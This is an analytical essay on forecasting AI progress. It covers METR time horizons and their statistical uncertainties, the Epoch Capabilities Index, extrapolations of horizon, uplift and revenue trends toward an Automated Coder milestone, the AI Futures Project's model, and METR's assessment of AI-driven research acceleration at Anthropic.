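METR uses bootstrapping to calculate the 95% interval it publishes with each horizon. A computer draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve to the resulting sample, repeats the process many times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons. The interval shows roughly how much the horizon might have differed if METR had chosen different tasks of the same kind.

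To find the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually completes and some that it usually fails. As models improve, METR runs out of tasks that they usually fail. If an AI still completes half of the longest tasks, its horizon is near the end of the available range, but there are few longer tasks to show how quickly its success declines. A few long tasks that happen to suit the AI can then shift the estimate by many hours.

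In late 2025, METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said, in a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, that the high upper end came from a shortage of long tasks and probably didn't reflect the model's real ability.

In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had timed only five of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the others were estimates.

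Errors in the human times add further uncertainty that the intervals leave out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

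ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much uncertainty in the human times matters. Including it widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the slope.

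The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon, sometimes in odd ways. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons after counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This change could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on trivial tasks, so a few careless mistakes on them flatten the entire curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

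METR still regards task selection as the main source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly with that logarithm for longer tasks. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both have multiplied their horizon by ten. This supports Lewis's objection, at least for the models of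 2023 and 2024, whose horizons were mostly between 2 and 30 minutes.

### The record so far

The table gives the main results from the spring of 2025 to the spring of 2026.

| First METR result | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
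| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows show the estimates that METR recalculated for the revised suite in January 2026. They are slightly too high for the newer models because they predate METR's March correction of a curve-fitting mistake, which had raised recent horizons by up to 20%. The Mythos figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which means it had an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a person about that long. Its chance fell to 50% for a task that would take a person two working days.

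On November 20, 2026, METR published results from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is similar to the reported rate, but the check is rough because the tasks changed during that period.

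In the original trend, covering 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate it grows a little more than threefold in a year, while with a doubling time of 3.6 months it grows tenfold. But the trend had already steepened well before November. On the revised suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

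Some of that steepening came from the choice of tasks. The old suite gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper for the same models. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but acknowledges that they measure a slightly different quantity. A forecaster who extends the line therefore has to choose both a starting year and a set of tasks, and these choices can change the forecast considerably.

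### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. When it published the Mythos result in May 2026, it added a notice to its website saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. A month earlier, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon."

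Longer tasks are slow and expensive to create. Developers have to design a job that takes a skilled person a week, write a program that can mark it fairly, and pay several people to attempt it. Some of those people will fail, leaving no usable completion time. Models' time horizons are doubling every few months, so a new set of tasks may soon be too easy. Kinniment and colleagues also found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Human times are a poor guide to difficulty when people do the work less well than the AI.

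METR says that measuring high reliability, such as a 99% horizon, would require many more short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If an AI would otherwise fail only one time in a hundred, a single task with a broken scoring program can account for most of its recorded failures.

AI has improved fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to measure work that depends on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

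These results matter to forecasters because AI research involves both programming that can be checked and deciding what is worth trying. A horizon of 27 hours is much stronger evidence about the first kind of work than about the second. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests but thought much more work was needed.

The method doesn't transfer easily to every other field either. METR has found similar exponential growth in several of them, starting from very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time a person took was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed. Researchers can still calculate a time horizon in such a field, but it has hardly any meaning.

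### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities than METR's chart because it combines many benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, and some are far harder than others, so averaging the percentages would be misleading. Epoch AI instead uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized school tests. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. If *s* is a model's expected score, then

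log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *α* × (*C* − *D*)

This equation has the same form as METR's, with *C* in place of the logarithm of the time horizon and *D* in place of the logarithm of human time. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores.

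This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and Model B scores 80%. On the harder one, Model B scores 20% and Model C scores 50%. Moving from 50% to 80%, or from 20% to 50%, multiplies the odds by four, so B is log 4, or about 1.4 units, above A, and C is the same distance above B. C is therefore about 2.8 units above A, although they took no test in common. When a benchmark saturates, the index can continue on harder ones if some models have informative scores on both.

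The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, like the size of a degree of temperature. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between their scores. Because zero on the scale has no meaning, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in estimating that the company's progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a trend of 29 points a year from METR's graph. At that rate, a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points between two models is about three weeks of progress.

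Nguyen and Fithian describe a tradeoff between the two measures. Epoch can include many more benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside the tests, but its index is harder to interpret. A reader who has never seen the tasks can understand "two hours of a programmer's work" but not "148 points."

The two measures may be more similar than they look. Nguyen and Fithian also used METR's data to calculate an ability score for each model, similar to the *C* in Epoch's equation. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved method. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may track general ability at software tasks more accurately than it tracks how long tasks take humans.

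Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also tests whether progress has sped up, by fitting several curves to four measures of progress using data from 2023 onward. A single straight line fitted three of the measures poorly (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks) because recent models had improved faster than the line predicted. The best fit was two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in late 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

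Errors in METR's human times can't explain the whole speed-up, because two of the three measures don't depend on timing people. The three measures are not fully independent, though, since the same kind of training improved performance on all of them. Epoch also found that, for any one measure, several continuously steepening curves fitted about as well as the pair of lines. A switch to a new, constant rate and a rate that keeps rising look much the same over the years measured so far, but they lead to very different forecasts when extended five more years.

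## From a rising measure to a capability milestone

No forecaster defines a milestone as a time horizon, so turning METR's chart into a date for a milestone like Automated Coder (AC) takes three steps, each of which adds uncertainty. The forecaster has to extend the trend, choose the time horizon that would count as the milestone, and allow for the difference between test tasks and real work.

### A worked example

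Suppose the horizon is now *h*₀ hours and doubles every *D* months. It will reach a threshold of *H* hours after

*D* × log₂(*H* / *h*₀) months

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings, which take a little over 22 months at 3.6 months each. The table starts from METR's 27-hour result of November 20, 2026, and compares the recent doubling time with the original trend's seven months.

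| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

The six dates span almost five years, though they all start from the same measurement. The choice of threshold moves them most. Raising it from a month to ten years adds about two years at the fast rate and four at the slow one, while using the slower doubling time adds between nine months and two years and eight months. But the thresholds differ by a factor of 120, and the doubling times by only a factor of two. For a forecaster who has already settled on a threshold of one working year, the doubling time matters more, because it moves that date by 21 months, while raising the threshold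 tenfold at the fast rate would move it by only 12.

The effects of the two choices also multiply. A longer doubling time delays the milestone more when more doublings remain, so a forecaster who is unsure about both ends up with a long tail of late dates.

An error in the starting value matters less. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the dates by four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the dates forward by less than four months even at the slow rate.

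Requiring higher reliability has a larger effect. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds at least eight months to the forecast at the fast rate and at least 16 at the slow one.

### Which trend to extend

Forecasters have disagreed about the recent rate since it first looked fast. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days before that. It also noted that the data fitted a single jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by progress close to the old rate. A forecaster who took that view would have extended the line at the slower rate from a higher starting point.

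*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, links the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, a company can increase it tenfold without spending much more overall, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, but the predicted period lasts another year.

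Forecasters can also overreact to one new result. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few in case it had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative, while warning that the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

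METR's best result for a public model in November was 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks, and unreleased models may do better. Still, Cotra based the first forecast on six years of data and the second largely on one noisy estimate.

### What horizon would count

AC is defined by whether a company would sooner give up its human software engineers or its AI, and the definition doesn't include task length. The AI Futures Project's own forecasters write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to AC, or even whether any finite one does, and they list this among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

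Both low and high thresholds can be reasonably defended. The case for a low one is that engineers rarely spend a year alone on a single task. They split a project into pieces of a few days or weeks, so an AI that could reliably do month-long pieces, and could also do the splitting, might replace them. The case for a high one is that an engineer who has been at a company for three years knows why the code looks as it does, which colleagues to ask and what customers complained about last time. METR deliberately leaves such knowledge out of its tasks. If the job depends on it, an AI could complete any task that comes with full instructions and still be unable to replace the engineer.

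Kokotajlo's threshold depends heavily on judgment. In early 2026 he lowered the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one, and the AI Futures Project attributed the change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". That model's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, and nobody had measured anything about year-long tasks. But the model was capable enough to make Kokotajlo think AC would require a shorter horizon than he had previously thought.

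Dividing the threshold by three removes 1.6 doublings. That is just over six months at a doubling time of four months, which Kokotajlo had shortened from five and a half months in the same update. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

However, the trend would have to speed up to reach a one-year threshold (2,000 hours) by mid-2028, Kokotajlo's date. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take 9.3 doublings, which at four months each would end in June 2029.

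### Faster-than-exponential growth

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which they call superexponential growth. One argument for it is that a skilled engineer who can run a six-month project can usually run a twelve-month one, because both require planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. If an AI acquires those skills, the step from six months to twelve may be much easier than the step from one hour to two. An AI that could match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

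Another argument is that AI increasingly helps to build the next AI. If that makes research faster, all measures of progress should speed up, whatever happens to the difficulty of long tasks.

Let each doubling take a fraction *r* of the time that the previous one took. Then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*) months

With *r* = 0.9, so that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the example changes as follows.

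| Threshold | Starting at 3.6 months: steady | Starting at 3.6 months: shrinking | Starting at 7 months: steady | Starting at 7 months: shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | September 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 | April 2028 |
| A working year | October 2028 | April 2028 | July 2030 | September 2029 |
| Ten working years | September 2029 | October 2028 | June 2032 | July 2030 |
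| No limit | Never | November 2029 | Never | September 2032 |

If AC requires a horizon of one working month, the assumption hardly matters, because only two or three doublings remain. If it requires ten working years, the assumption moves the date about one year earlier at the fast rate and two years earlier at the slow one. If it requires an unlimited horizon, the trend gets there only under this assumption, because the shrinking doublings add up to a finite time even though there are infinitely many of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that their predictions can differ vastly as a result.

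The record so far partly supports both sides. If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found, horizons should have grown quickly in that range and more slowly beyond it. Instead, growth sped up, which makes the recent acceleration harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale.

But the best-known superexponential curve was too steep. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that METR had measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and a reply pointed out that the curve in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview still fell short of four hours in May 2026. A trend can therefore accelerate and still fall behind a forecast that assumed too much acceleration. Long tasks may also be harder to learn, because an AI can't easily make thousands of attempts at a one-year task, as it can with a one-hour task.

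### Extrapolating uplift

Because of these problems, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead looked for quantities with a clearer link to AC, and in August 2026 they added two. Their favorite is coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Someone whom AI doesn't help at all has an uplift of 1, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If *U*₀ is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift at AC, the wait is

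*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The figure of 20 has a more definite basis than the one-year horizon. The AI Futures Project's full model simulates how AI and human labor combine, and in the median case it gives an uplift of 32 when AC arrives. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20 because the model leaves out the possibility that companies use AIs to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The table shows that using 32 instead of 20 hardly changes the date. Each row after the first changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs.

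| Inputs | Date for AC |
|---|---|
| Uplift of 2 now, doubling time of 5 months, uplift of 20 at AC | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 now | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | April 2030 |

Forecasters who use time horizons know roughly where AI stands but have to guess what level it needs to reach. With uplift, they have a fair idea of the target but are unsure of the current value, and changing that value from 1.04 to 4 shifts the forecast by more than two and a half years.

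Both ends of that range come from studies. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study published in February 2026, but thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April had a geometric mean of 4. Kokotajlo also took into account a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift for all AI research labor, not only coding, at 1.7.

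Uplift is closer to the milestone than a time horizon is because it concerns the same work in the same setting. An engineer at an AI company deals with vague requests, old code and colleagues' reviews, and if AI doesn't help with those, the engineer's uplift stays low. Measuring uplift therefore already covers much of the third step, from test tasks to real work. But most of the evidence comes from asking people how much faster they work, and few can know, because they would have to compare the week they had with the same week without AI.

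METR showed how wrong such impressions can be in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Those tools are now outdated, since the best models of the time had horizons of about an hour, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

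A steady bias distorts the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level. Anthropic's employees reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the reported gain (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens that to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If employees always report four times the true gain, the doubling time stays the same, but the true gain is two doublings lower than reported. At Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, AC then arrives ten months later.

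If survey bias grows as people become more enthusiastic, some of the apparent growth in uplift would not be real. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

The trend could also slow down or speed up. Halstead suggests that AI's honesty and judgment might come to limit how much work engineers can hand over, in which case better technical skill alone would add less uplift than it has so far. In the full model, the gain instead grows faster near AC as AI takes over the last tasks that people still do. In November, Lifland and colleagues similarly extrapolated self-reported uplift for all research labor and got mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. They warned that the self-reports might be too optimistic and the exponential too conservative.

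### Extrapolating revenue

The other new quantity is the leading AI company's revenue, which is useful because accountants record it. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than to the date, so that a slowdown in building data centers or a speed-up from automated research affects the forecast. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it had just reached AC.

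Customers pay for work that is useful to them, so revenue, like uplift, reflects real jobs. But the threshold is again a guess. If revenue grew sixfold a year, which is within the range of the authors' median estimates, a company would go from $300 billion to $1 trillion in eight months. It isn't obvious which of these amounts is closer to AC. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to an October TechCrunch report cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), but few people would conclude from this that its models were less capable than expected.

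The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for AC, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is rather weak evidence, because the authors chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting the uplift inputs. The methods also share assumptions about how quickly AI will improve, so if that improvement slows, all the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

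### Test tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest or state that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion follows from the chart only if success on METR's tasks carries over to those workers' jobs.

One direct check is to give AI agents work that clients have paid for. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Many of the projects had taken people days, while the longest time horizons were then only a few hours, so METR's chart would also have implied many failures. This first result is now more than a year old and most of the projects were not programming, so it is a better guide to how uneven AI was in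 2025 than to when AC will arrive.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

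*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the success rates that OpenAI published for its agents in November. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The two announcements are compatible, since a system that can do some three-day tasks may still fail at half of the three-hour ones.

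A success rate of 46% puts the 50% horizon for this work at around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings. If the horizon on real research grows as fast as the one on METR's tasks, it lags by about a year at the fast rate and nearly two years at the slow one. Every date in the worked example would move later by that much.

The gap looks wider when the standard is higher. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate the 80% horizons that METR's trend implies, and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes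 in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. At the fast rate, a gap of 33 times equals 18 months of growth, and a gap of 133 times equals 25 months.

These ratios probably overstate the problem. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also responds to the objections that the Epoch index may not be the ideal yardstick, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks matter a great deal at this level of reliability. If a fifth of the requests in a company's records are unclear, mistaken or beyond anyone's ability, even a perfect worker couldn't succeed at more than 80%. A fair comparison would need people's success rates on the same requests.

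One interpretation is that gains on real work follow gains on tests after a delay. Developers in METR's original study were 19% slower with AI, while those in the follow-up about a year later were somewhat faster, although the two results are hard to compare because the participants changed. Models also keep getting better at the ordinary skills that messy work requires, such as finding the right file or asking for a missing detail. On this view, a forecaster should add a year or two to the extrapolated date and otherwise trust the trend.

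Alternatively, the tests may leave out something that doesn't improve at the same pace. Naam found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the gap was widening, and adding a fixed number of months can't correct for that. Other people may also limit progress. In October Ars Technica reported on a study of coding agents. According to AI Forecast Ledger's summary, developers produced more code but did not finish more software, because the time people spent reviewing the code offset the gains.

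For AC, a delay is the better explanation so far, though not a secure one. Programs can check much of software engineering, so developers can train AI on increasingly realistic work, and four months of one company's data is a short record. A delay is a poorer explanation for milestones that depend on research judgment. Choosing a new research direction, for example, is hard to train because success can be slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. A forecaster who adds two years for such work assumes it follows the same curve, but METR has no curve for it yet.

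## Forecasts from people who see a technical path

Some forecasters think the route to advanced AI is already visible. In their view, companies train larger models with existing methods, the models take over more of the research, and the faster research produces better models, which take over still more. This route doesn't depend on a discovery that no one can yet describe. Forecasting then means estimating how much computation and research the route needs and how soon companies can supply them.

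### From biological anchors to a feedback loop

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in a 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. The report used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) with 2020 algorithms. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 30 years of learning, or about a billion seconds, takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the high end, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Four more anchors fell in between, most of them based on training a network about as powerful as a brain.

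Cotra assigned probabilities to the six anchors, then projected how fast algorithms would improve, computation would get cheaper and budgets would grow. The forecast treated transformative AI as possible once a project could afford the required computation, which gave a median date of about 2050. The highest anchor requires 10^17 times as much computation as the lowest, a gap of 56 doublings. If the computation available for training doubled every year, these two anchors would give dates 56 years apart, so the forecast depended heavily on how Cotra weighted the anchors.

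Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy at the time, built on this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson kept the training requirement but let AI gradually automate cognitive work, including improving algorithms and chips, so each advance made the next come sooner. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

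### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, has a similar loop, but within a single leading AI company. Engineers write the code for experiments, chips run them, and researchers decide what to try next.

The inputs are forecasts of the company's number of employees and its computing power for training models, running experiments and operating its own AI coders. In these forecasts, both follow recent trends at first, then grow more slowly as money, chips and electricity get harder to find.

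From these the model calculates effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms:

*E* = *C* × *S*

Here *C* is the computation used in training and *S* is software efficiency. A company that uses ten times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient raises its effective compute 30-fold.

Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do. Below the level that an AC would need, people still do some of the coding, and their slower work limits how much gets done in total. The authors first estimated that level from METR's time horizons. Since August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each author has weighted that method against the two methods based on uplift and revenue.

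More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because the company has a limited number of chips for running experiments. The model combines coding labor and experimental compute so that adding more of one helps less and less while the other stays fixed. It then multiplies the result by research taste, since a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. AI's research taste improves with effective compute. The simulated company reaches SAR when its AIs can do all the coding and match the best human researchers' taste.

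The last step feeds research effort, *R*, back into software efficiency. In simplified form,

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R* / *S*^β

where *k* is a constant and *β* reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste, which raises *R*. Whether progress then speeds up depends on which of two effects is larger. If *β* is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort rises. If the better AI multiplies research effort by 2.5, growth speeds up by 25%. If it multiplies effort by only 1.6, growth slows by 20%, even though AI is doing more of the research than before.

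The model outputs the dates when the company reaches AC, SAR, TED-AI and finally superintelligence. In August the authors began simulating training runs, because a better algorithm doesn't help until the company trains a model with it. That change made very fast progress after AC less likely.

### How uncertainty enters the model

Nobody knows the right value of *β*, or how much taste AI gains from each tenfold increase in effective compute. Each forecaster therefore gives a probability distribution for every such parameter. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the simulation and records the dates, then repeats this thousands of times. If 2,000 of 10,000 runs reach AC by the end of 2028, the model's cumulative probability for that date is 20%.

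The model turns opinions about parameters into a forecast of dates, which is useful because people find it easier to judge whether a growth rate is plausible than whether a date such as 2031 is. It can also show which parameter matters most. But the width of the curve depends on the distributions the forecasters choose, and it leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong.

For that reason, each forecaster adjusts the curve by judgment as a last step. The model leaves out, for example, AI's effect on chip production, which could speed up progress, and shortages of training data, which could slow it down. Kokotajlo used this step to widen the December 2025 forecast at both ends.

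### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The model's central quantity is how much AI speeds up AI progress, which outsiders could only guess at until late 2026. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

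METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures most fully.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
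| The same data under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see progress that way.

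METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

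Readers can't check the 80% figure because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Some support comes from what Anthropic told METR privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly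 already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But Anthropic thought its estimate of the speedup was more likely to be too high than too low.

### From 2x to 1.7x

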